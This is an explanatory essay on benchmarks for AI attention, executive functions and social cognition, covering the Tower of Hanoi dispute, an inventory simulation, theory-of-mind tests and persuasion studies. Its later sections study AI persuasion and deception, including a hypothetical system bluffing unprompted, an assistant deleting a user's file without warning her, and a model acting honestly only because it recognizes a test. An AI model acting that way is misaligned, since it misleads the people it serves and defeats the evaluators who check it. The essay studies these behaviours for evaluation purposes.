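People need selective attention because they can't take in everything at once. A transformer can process a whole document in one go, so one could object that it has no scarce resource to allocate, and that these tests test for a human limitation the machine doesn't have.

If that were true, extra text would do no harm. UNREAL also used LOFT, another long-text benchmark, and found that reading a selection of passages gave better results than reading the full context, however many passages were selected. Selection can only remove information, so the extra text must have made the results worse. The attention operation itself may be partly responsible, because its weights add up to 1 and giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

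But competition between tokens can't explain all of the harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and when they masked it so that the models couldn't attend to it. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so they can't reduce the weight on the relevant ones.

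The objection is partly right, because a drop in accuracy on longer texts does not by itself show a failure of selective attention. Some of the drop in NoLiMa may have another cause. Interference cost is better evidence because the length stays the same and only the content of the distractors changes. UNREAL compares random and similar passages in this way, and the similar ones lowered performance more.

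It is also unclear how people would do on these tests. NoLiMa compares each model with its own score on short texts. The longest texts in its main comparison have about 24,000 words, which would take a person about 100 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. By the time they reached the question about Dresden, a reader might well have forgotten where Yuki lived. Even if they could go back and search the text, they would need to know what to look for.

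## Testing executive functions

A system can have good enough attention to find the line in a contract that moves a deadline, yet still follow a schedule that no longer works. Using that information to change the schedule takes executive functions, which Burnell and colleagues divide into six. An assistant that orders food for a hospital kitchen would need all of them.

| Function | What it is | In the hospital kitchen |
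|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | choosing goals and keeping to them | staying within the monthly budget through hundreds of orders |
| Planning | working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal | timing deliveries so that nothing spoils before the holidays |
| Inhibitory control | holding back a habitual response | not sending the usual order to a ward that has closed |
| Cognitive flexibility | switching between tasks or ways of thinking | changing from fresh to frozen food when the cold store fails |
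| Conflict resolution | choosing between contradictory goals, facts or responses | handling a dietitian's request that breaks the budget |
| Working memory | manipulating information while using it | scaling a recipe for 340 patients, 12 of whom can't eat it |

In people, these abilities are related but distinct. In 2000 the psychologist Akira Miyake and colleagues tested students on three of them: switching between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibiting habitual responses. The three were moderately correlated, but treating them as separate factors fitted the scores better than treating them as one. The students' results on a tower puzzle, which psychologists often use to test planning, were related mainly to inhibition. One possible reason is that the solution sometimes requires moving a piece away from its final position.

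### The classic tests in words

Psychologists designed most tests of executive functions for people looking at cards, screens or pegs. Converting these tests to text for a language model can remove what made them difficult.

| Test | What people do | What changes in text |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | name the ink colour of a word, such as "green" printed in red | the ink colour becomes another word, so reading is no longer a stronger habit than naming the colour |
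| Wisconsin Card Sorting | work out a sorting rule from feedback, then do it again after the rule changes | all the earlier choices and feedback stay in view |
| *n*-back | say whether each letter matches the one *n* steps earlier | the model can look back at the letters |
| Task switching | alternate between two rules, such as "odd or even?" and "above or below 5?" | people mostly slow down after a switch, but for a model the tester has to count mistakes |
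| Tower puzzles | rearrange discs or balls on pegs, one at a time | the model has to keep track of positions it can't see, and write out every move |

A low score may also mean that the model misunderstood the instructions. Suppose the letters are K, T, K, T, T. In a 2-back test, the third and fourth letters are matches. A model that reports only the fifth letter as a match has done a 1-back test without a mistake. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them* (2024) looked for such patterns after an earlier study had concluded from GPT-3.5's low scores that its working memory was limited. The weakest models made errors consistent with using the wrong value of *n*. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift into another as its errors accumulated, while the best models kept to the right task. GPT-3.5 may therefore have had more trouble maintaining a goal than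 holding letters in memory.

Human baselines can be weak too. *Think Fast* (2026) includes 340 text versions of the Tower of London, in which people rearrange three coloured balls on pegs that hold three, two and one. The puzzles take between one and seven moves, and the model must use the fewest possible. The human times, from 1.2 to 46.2 seconds, are estimates from a formula that adds, for example, 2.5 seconds for each counter-intuitive move, rather than measurements of people solving these puzzles.

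### What the models scored

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave text versions of several classic tests to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They used 30 wordings of each test and took the human figures from earlier research.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | 70–80% correct | 27–44% correct |
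| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 93–96% correct | about 40–60% correct |
| Repeating digits in order | about 7 digits | nearly perfect even with 50 digits |
| Repeating digits in reverse | about 5 digits | smaller models got worse after 15–20 digits |

Reversing a list of digits was harder for the models than repeating it, as it is for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models' working memory is weaker than their short-term memory. But even the smaller models could reverse far more digits than a typical person can. The list also remained in their input, so repeating it was closer to copying than to remembering.

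The models' low card-sorting scores are not clear evidence of inflexibility, because the models may not have learned the rules in the first place. A model that picked one of the three possible rules (colour, shape and number) at random for each card would be right about a third of the time. The models did little better, and their accuracy didn't rise as they got more feedback on the same rule. They also gave the answer that fitted the previous rule 31% to 50% of the time. Psychologists would normally interpret this as a failure to switch, but that interpretation only holds if the model had worked out the previous rule. A version of the test in which the rule never changes would help separate the two explanations. If the models fail that too, their main problem is learning from feedback.

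In the flanker task, the models had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. They were almost always right when the surrounding letters called for the same response. When those letters called for the other response, the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always followed the surrounding letters would have scored 0%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble suppressing a response or understanding the idea of a centre. Putting spaces between the letters, or surrounding the target with letters that call for no response, could help to distinguish these explanations.

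De Langis and colleagues did not let any of the six models reason in writing before answering, because the human versions of the tests demand quick reactions that leave little time for deliberate thought. This suits a comparison of quick responses, but the results are a poor guide to current systems, most of which can reason at length. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports a much better result on card sorting for models that also accept images.

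### A habit to suppress

Inhibitory control is hard to test because the test must involve a habit to inhibit. The Stroop task is difficult for people because they have years of practice at reading words. A language model may have no habitual preference between two responses that first appear in the prompt.

Habits can come from training. A tester can check for them by changing one fact in a famous riddle, as with the bat-and-ball puzzle. In one riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, and the usual solution takes seven crossings. If the tester changes the boat to hold all three, one crossing is enough.

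If a model still answers seven, two controls would strengthen the case that habit is the cause. The tester could ask the same easy question about a courier, three parcels and a lift, to check that the model can solve it when nothing looks familiar. The tester should also tell the model that the wording is deliberate, because it might reasonably assume that the user had misremembered the riddle. Comparing models would still be difficult, because one that has never seen the riddle has no habitual answer to suppress and could outscore a model with better inhibitory control. Testers can therefore ask the original riddle too and exclude models that don't know its solution.

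Repetition in the prompt can create a new habit. Suppose an assistant reviews 200 refund requests one by one and must approve all except those from closed accounts. In one version, 10 of the requests come from closed accounts, and in another, 100 do. If, over many runs, it wrongly approves 30% of the closed-account requests in the first version and 4% in the second, the long series of approvals has probably made it harder to refuse. It might instead have stopped noticing the account status, which would be a failure of attention. The tester can check this by having it write down the status before each decision. An assistant that writes "closed" and then approves the refund has noticed the exception but failed to hold back.

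### The dispute over the tower puzzle

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily a planning test can measure something other than planning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The tests used four puzzles that the researchers could make harder without changing the rules.

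One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs stands on the first of three pegs, and the player has to move it to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time but started to fail at eight discs. On all four puzzles, the accuracy of every reasoning model eventually fell to about zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

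Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river. Some versions had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, but an answer correctly stating that would still have scored zero.

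Lawsen also argued that the tower puzzle required very long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 discs. An early version of the comment assumed that the models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where they failed. The corrected figure is much less damaging to the Apple study. Lawsen replied that models stop early by choice, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

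When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models were usually right. But this was a preliminary test with few trials. Many textbooks and websites also contain such programs, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs. They pointed out that most models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the eight-disc tower, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of space. They also tested whether randomness in how models choose tokens caused the failures. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disc puzzles instead of 18.2%.

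These replies deal well with the output limit, but not with the possibility that small errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the number of discs. It would complete the puzzle without a mistake 73% of the time with five discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight, and almost never with ten. This looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable on every move. An early first mistake fits this explanation too, since half of all attempts would go wrong within 69 moves. The best evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

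### What a fair version would need

A fair test would first use a program to check that every puzzle has a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeats the river experiment with only solvable versions. A tester could also include impossible puzzles on purpose, as long as "impossible" is an acceptable answer. The answers should fit easily within the output limit, and the instructions should explicitly require the model to list every move.

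The test also needs to separate choosing a move from carrying it out. In *LEAD* (2026), models receive the solution method and must write down each move and the resulting position. If a model moves the right disc but records it on the wrong peg, the error is in its record-keeping rather than its choice of move. *LEAD* also gives the model only the current position and asks for one move, so that earlier text can't affect its answer.

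The standard tower is a poor test of planning even with these changes. As Lawsen notes, a simple procedure determines every move, so a longer solution mainly requires more care. A memorized solution would be less useful if the discs started in one irregular arrangement and had to end in another. People should take the same test, with pencil and paper if the model can write notes. Neither side in the dispute compared the models with people, and many adults would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

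*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles of this kind. Scheduling problems are closer to ordinary work. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model overall on the Kaggle contest's shift-scheduling entry, scored 100.0 on small problems and 53.8 on large ones.

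### Recognizing a problem and dealing with it

A system can fail at a long task by misreading the situation, or by reading it correctly and doing the wrong thing. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to tell these failures apart. A model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week it reads a report, places an order and explains in writing what it thinks is happening.

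Hidden problems can arise in six areas: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the canal that the ships use. The model gets data only on symptoms, such as longer waits at the port. Sending a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so recognizing problems early saves money.

Deb and Krishnan compare the model's costs with those of two programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores all the symptoms. The other, the reference program, gets the same weekly information as the model, calculates how likely each hidden problem is, and tries out possible orders on about 200 simulated futures.

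skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's skill was 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26. A second language model reads the weekly explanations and records which problems they mention. Here are the averages over 50 simulated worlds, one of which had to be left out of the skill scores:

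| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Skill | Worlds in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more on average than a rule that ignored every symptom. One ordered too little and the other too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion and stopped ordering by sea. It counted 104 units in transit as stock, although many were stuck behind that congestion, and it ended with four weeks of empty shelves. The reference program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its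 freight price for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

Deb and Krishnan also count how often the shelves were empty in weeks when a model had named a real problem. When problems lasted for many weeks, the shelves were empty in 34% to 43% of those weeks. These cases can't all be counted as failures to act, because the problems that models notice tend to be the worst ones. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one.

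The test does not fully separate recognizing a problem from acting on it. The scores don't count false alarms, so a model that reported all six problems every week would appear to detect everything. The reference program also knows the exact odds that congestion will last another week, while the models get only a description in words. A model that orders too little may therefore have misjudged how long the congestion would last, which is a failure to understand the situation rather than a failure to act on it. Giving the models the same odds would show how much of the gap remains. Each model played each world only once, but the differences in skill are probably too large to be due to chance.

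### Keeping to a goal

Models show a related weakness in longer simulations. In *RetailBench* (2026), they ran a shop for up to 180 days and made some sensible decisions, but didn't follow a consistent policy. They acted on about one to eight products a day and missed 33% to 88% of the opportunities to sell products in high demand.

Such results can't show whether a model forgot its goal or remembered it and planned badly. Reminding the model of the goal can help distinguish the two. Suppose an assistant writes captions for 300 museum photographs, each of which must be under 12 words. If it breaks the limit in 2% of the first 50 captions and 30% of the last 50, the tester can run the task again and repeat the instruction every ten photographs. If violations stay near 2%, the assistant had probably forgotten the limit in the first run. If they still rise to 30%, something else caused them.

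*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) identified a distinctive pattern of planning failure in an agent that answered questions by following a chain of links between facts. When the agent took whichever link looked best at the time, its accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer, mostly because of a bad choice near the start. With no other change, the same model did better when it looked several links ahead before choosing.

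Early mistakes also make failures harder to count. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. Errors in carrying out actions, such as repeating a command that had just failed, made up 45.1%, and errors of planning and strategy made up 24.0%. But only 35% of the action errors were original faults rather than results of an earlier mistake, compared with 46% of the planning errors, so a simple count understates planning's share of the problem.

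### A winning contest entry

Turn Bench, the prize-winning entry by zxsimon and a partner, consists of simple games in which the situation changes partway through.

In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target then changes, sometimes without an announcement, which may change the best strategy. Some models made a basic mistake at the start. Better models recognized the new target but kept to the old plan. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

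The farm games handle task impurity well in one respect. The program awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, so later arithmetic errors don't count against its flexibility. This works because models that switched almost always went on to win.

The battle games are harder. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to discover which of them do well against which opponents. In one game, Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others until about turn 13. The strengths then reversed, and the model didn't look for a new match. zxsimon attributes this to weak working memory as well as inflexibility, but one game isn't enough to separate the two. A version that displays all the earlier results on every turn could help distinguish them.

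Five people tried the games and found them easy, which is encouraging, but five is far too few for a human baseline. zxsimon also concedes that the games don't closely match any real job, and that nobody has shown that the scores stay stable when the wording changes.

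## Testing social cognition

A system that works with people also has to take account of what they know, want and expect, because a plan that suits one person may annoy another. Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into social perception, theory of mind and social skills.

Suppose an assistant joins a video call about repairs to a block of flats. The manager says the lift will be out of use for a week, and a tenant says "lovely" in a flat voice. Recognising from her tone that she isn't pleased takes social perception, which also covers reading facial expressions and body language. Working out that she is upset because nobody has told her about the goods lift takes theory of mind. Mentioning the goods lift without making her look foolish takes social skills, which include following social norms, cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving.

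A transcript of someone saying "lovely" sarcastically records only the word, so a text-only test can't measure how well a system interprets tone of voice. A tester could record actors saying the same sentences sincerely and sarcastically, half of each, and ask the system which are sarcastic, giving it either the recordings or the transcripts. A system given only the transcripts should score about 50%. One that scores 85% with the recordings must be using the speakers' voices.

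Most research on language models has concentrated on theory of mind, which is easier to test in writing.

### A key in a drawer

The standard test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for young children in 1983. For example, a child is told that Nadia puts her bicycle key in a drawer and goes out, and that Tom moves it to a hook in the hall while she is away. The child is then asked where Nadia will look for the key first. To answer correctly that she will look in the drawer, the child has to distinguish where the key is from where Nadia thinks it is.

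The training data of language models includes many such stories, and in nearly all of them the answer is the first place. Small changes to a story can make a memorized answer wrong.

| Version | Where Nadia will look first |
|---|---|
| The original story | the drawer |
| Tom texts her the new place and she reads the message | the hook |
| Tom texts her, but her phone is dead until after she has looked | the drawer |
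| She watches through the window as he moves the key | the hook |

A model that always names the first place, or always names the last, gets two of the four right. If the tester gives credit only when all four answers are right, a model that guesses at random between the two places will pass one set in 16 on average.

A wrong answer could come from careless reading, so the tester can also ask where the key is now and whether Nadia has read the message. A model that answers both correctly but is wrong about where she will look probably has trouble tracking what she believes.

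### Early claims and rebuttals

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) reported that language models had significant difficulty with social situations and false beliefs, even though they could write convincing stories and dialogue. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford claimed that theory of mind had emerged in newer models, much as it does in children. In the version of his paper published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

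Tomer Ullman of Harvard replied within weeks of the first claim. In one of Kosinski's stories, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she thought it held chocolate. *ToMBench* (2024) describes how such trivial changes drastically lowered models' scores, which suggests that the models had relied on superficial patterns. Kosinski's published version partly addressed this criticism by giving credit for a task only if the model answered eight variants correctly, including ones where the character knew the truth.

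James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people on a broader set of tasks. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognizing a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Its answers to further questions suggested that GPT-4 could tell when the speaker probably didn't know the fact, but avoided committing to an answer. If so, its low score reflected caution more than a lack of social understanding.

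### Results from 2026

Results from more recent tests are mixed. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of task, in two languages. The models did much better on some kinds of task than on others. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models extract facts and beliefs from stories. Every model was worse at extracting what each character believed than what was true.

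The lowest scores come from *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026). Models had to predict what a character would do given what the character knew, and to notice when someone acted on knowledge they couldn't have had, such as a detective who asks about a letter before anyone has mentioned it. Most leading models scored close to random, and people did far better. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted people's actions sensibly in one setting but much less well in another with the same logic. Its predictions also didn't match what it said the people were thinking. The paper tested only this one, fairly old model.

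Yet Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, reports that GPT-5 outperformed a group of people on a task that seems harder. *Theory of Mind Beyond Conversational Persuasion* describes the task, in which a system must make another agent believe something through its actions rather than by talking, as someone might leave a light on to make a burglar think the house is occupied.

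Differences between models probably explain part of this conflict, and the form of the question may explain more. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that most tests skip the first step, deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about other people's minds at all. A model asked what Nadia believes no longer has to decide this. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests models may use what they know about beliefs only when the situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This would fit the poor results on the detective kind of story, where nothing in the plot draws attention to what she knows.

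### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Beyond Words*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of social cognition measure only whether a model can infer a person's mistaken belief, not whether it uses that inference to help. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old draft because she thinks she saved the final version somewhere else, and the assistant can see that she didn't. The assistant might answer correctly if asked what she believes, but still delete the file without warning her.

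In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 seemed to track characters' beliefs very well but had trouble using them to choose what to do. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that leading models could often say what a person knew but couldn't reliably use that to predict or judge the person's behaviour.

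Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, measured the gap with a very simple game. They call predicting others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind and adapting to it "functional" theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, which is how much reward a model misses:

regret per round = the average, over all rounds, of (reward from the best possible play − reward the model got)

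In one experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. A player who noticed the pattern at once could score nearly 100, while random play would average 0. The researchers also asked the model to predict the partner's moves. The table converts their regret figures into points out of 100.

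| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points if it had acted on its predictions | Points it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 46 | 93 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted that the partner would play rock again but still chose its own moves almost at random. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, played far better than it could have by relying on its predictions. A test of prediction alone would therefore have ranked these models in the wrong order.

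Playing each move a third of the time is well justified in game theory because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this may be the right aim when every player is an ideal AI system. But people are predictable and make mistakes, and a partner that ignores this gives up most of what it could gain, or all of it if it plays evenly in this game.

Much of the failure apparently came from trouble using information in a long prompt. In another experiment, the researchers told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so it only had to pick the winning reply. It still won about 76 points, fewer than the learning program won without that help. High regret therefore doesn't by itself show poor theory of mind, and testers should include a control in which the model is told its partner's next move.

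*Agentic Large Language Models* considers three explanations of the gap. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent other people's beliefs without connecting them to its choices. Asking models to predict what their partner will do before they act often helps, which supports the second explanation. But the third looks better for Mixtral, which won only about 36 points when Riemer and colleagues put its own prediction in its prompt, even though the prediction was right 92% of the time.

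Newer models may have closed some of the gap. The DeepSeek model already matched the learning program against partners with a fixed move, but at rock, paper, scissors against a partner that copied its previous move, it won only about 9 points to the program's 78. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* (2026) introduces ToMA ("Theory of Mind-to-Action"), a benchmark that tests for the same problem in cooperative and competitive situations. The paper reports that models still infer what others are thinking and then choose actions that don't fit, and proposes making them analyse the other side's perspective before they decide. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in a simulated physical environment.

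### Bargaining and hidden roles

Negotiation can show whether a system finds out what its partner wants. Suppose a buyer and a seller must agree on a price and a delivery date. The buyer can gain up to 20 points on price and 80 on delivery, and the seller up to 80 on price and 20 on delivery. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 50 points. If the buyer gets the early delivery and the seller gets the high price, each gets 80. Neither sees the other's points, so to find the better deal they have to ask or notice what the other side gives up easily.

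The tester should record both sides' points. A system that gets 100 points and leaves its partner with none may have negotiated very well, or its partner may concede to everyone. Testing several systems against the same partner helps to distinguish these two cases.

Sotopia, a widely used benchmark, has models role-play characters with private social goals, such as borrowing money from a friend without harming the friendship. *Infusing Theory of Mind* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models achieved more of their goals when prompted to write down the characters' mental states between turns. This is further evidence that some models don't use all of their social understanding unless prompted to.

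In games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf or Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone argues about whom to vote out. Google has added a game of this kind to Kaggle's Game Arena as a benchmark. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents games as a controlled setting for testing how safely agents behave.

The overall win rate is a poor score for such a game because it combines lying, detecting lies and luck with teammates. Scoring each role separately is better. In a game with seven players and two werewolves, an honest player who votes at random in the first round has a one in three chance of choosing a werewolf. If a system chooses a werewolf 50% of the time over many games, it has learned something from the conversation. When the system is a werewolf, the tester can count how often the honest players vote for it.

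Even then, the scores are hard to interpret. zxsimon suggests that a game makes a good cognitive test if it is simple and has a clear winning strategy that is closely tied to the ability being tested. The negotiation above meets these conditions fairly well. Werewolf has simple rules, but the best thing to say depends on six other players, and a system might lose because it forgot who accused whom.

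### Persuading people

Persuasion has a clearer outcome because testers can measure whether real people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, released their first results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

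In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the human persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

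| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

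The last row compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By that method, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. In the first two experiments, none of the researchers' 318 main estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI average.

The models' lead depended on their writing longer replies faster, which matters for a cognitive profile. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

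AI's lead over experts is therefore weak evidence that it understands people better. That lead seems to come largely from producing more claims in the time available, and DeepMind's taxonomy doesn't include speed. But the slowed-down models still did as well as coached champions, who moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did. The models would score high on persuasion at either speed against a baseline of ordinary adults.

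The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Relative to the control group's average gift, conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average by 21.3 pence, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, so they don't show how AI compares with a friend or a canvasser at the door.

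### Partners, judges and norms

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so many social tests use another AI model as the partner. If both sides run on the same model, they may cooperate well only because they have the same habits. For example, both might open every negotiation by proposing an equal split. A high average score could then hide how poorly the model cooperates with other partners. Riemer and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple programs as partners, since models that play with copies of themselves tend to produce exchanges like those in their training data. A tester can also mix programs, people and models from several companies, and include some partners that are stubborn or confused.

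Using a model as the judge causes a similar problem, because it may give higher marks to long, polite answers like its own. Scoring the outcome, such as the points in the negotiation or the pence given to charity, avoids the need for a judge. When a test needs a judgement, such as whether an apology was tactful, people should also rate a sample of the conversations the model judged. If models from two companies each give their own company's system the highest marks, and the human raters agree with neither, the tester shouldn't trust the models' ratings.

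People also disagree about the right response to a social situation, particularly across cultures. In Iran, a taxi driver may politely refuse payment, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. In Norway, a driver who says the ride is free probably means it. An answer key that marks "thank the driver and leave" as correct would be right for Norway but wrong for Iran, even if the question were translated into Persian.

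A better item would state where the conversation takes place and use raters who live there. The tester can then score an answer by the share of those raters who find it acceptable. If 90% would insist on paying, insisting scores 0.9. Items on which local raters split evenly are poor tests of norms, although they may be good tests of whether a system asks for clarification before making assumptions. Choosing people for the human baseline is a separate decision.

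### Scoring deception

Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion because people have these abilities, but note that both could be harmful in some contexts. Bluffing in a card game is harmless, and a system that can recognize a bluff may be better at protecting people from scams. A high score for deception doesn't show that a system is dishonest, because the score measures ability and the propensity to deceive needs a separate test.

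To measure ability, a tester can tell a system that it is playing a game and has to convince a buyer that someone else has made an offer for a van. To measure propensity, the tester asks for a good price and doesn't mention bluffing. Suppose three systems each sell 100 vans under both sets of instructions, with these results:

| | Bluffs when told to | Buyers who believe those bluffs | Bluffs when not told to |
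|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 76 | 2 |
| System B | 40 | 32 | 1 |
| System C | 95 | 19 | 30 |

By the number of buyers fooled in the game, A is the best deceiver and B is less than half as good. But B refused to bluff 60 times, and when it did bluff, buyers believed it 80% of the time, just as they believed A. Counting refusals as failures would confuse B's reluctance with a lack of skill. (B might have refused the harder cases, so its 80% is only a rough guide.)

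C is the least able to deceive buyers but the most likely to try. If its bluffs work equally often in both conditions, it would mislead about six buyers in 100 without being asked to, compared with fewer than two for A. A customer choosing a sales assistant should therefore worry more about C. As with any test of propensity, however, a system might behave honestly only because it recognized the test.

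Publishing such tests has risks. A benchmark gives developers a target, and a public ranking of the most deceptive or persuasive models would help scammers choose one. The test conversations may be even more useful to scammers. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 of theirs, partly because transcripts that record how much each conversation changed someone's mind could help train more persuasive models. The transcripts also often contain personal data.

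Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. As a compromise, testers could publish the method and the overall scores, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and let an independent auditor read the full conversations under a confidentiality agreement. They could also rank systems publicly on how well they detect deception, and report the ability to deceive only to developers and safety institutes. Some risk would remain, because a developer could use a system that detects lies well to train another system to lie better.

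## Comparing a system with people and building its profile

How good a system looks depends on which people testers compare it with. In the persuasion experiments, for example, AI had a much smaller lead over coached debaters than over ordinary people.

Burnell and colleagues would use the same kind of sample for all ten faculties, a large, demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a wide sample to cover the full range of human ability, but they leave out people with less schooling because real-world tasks draw on knowledge and skills that usually develop in adulthood and through formal education. Participants would get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools as the system.

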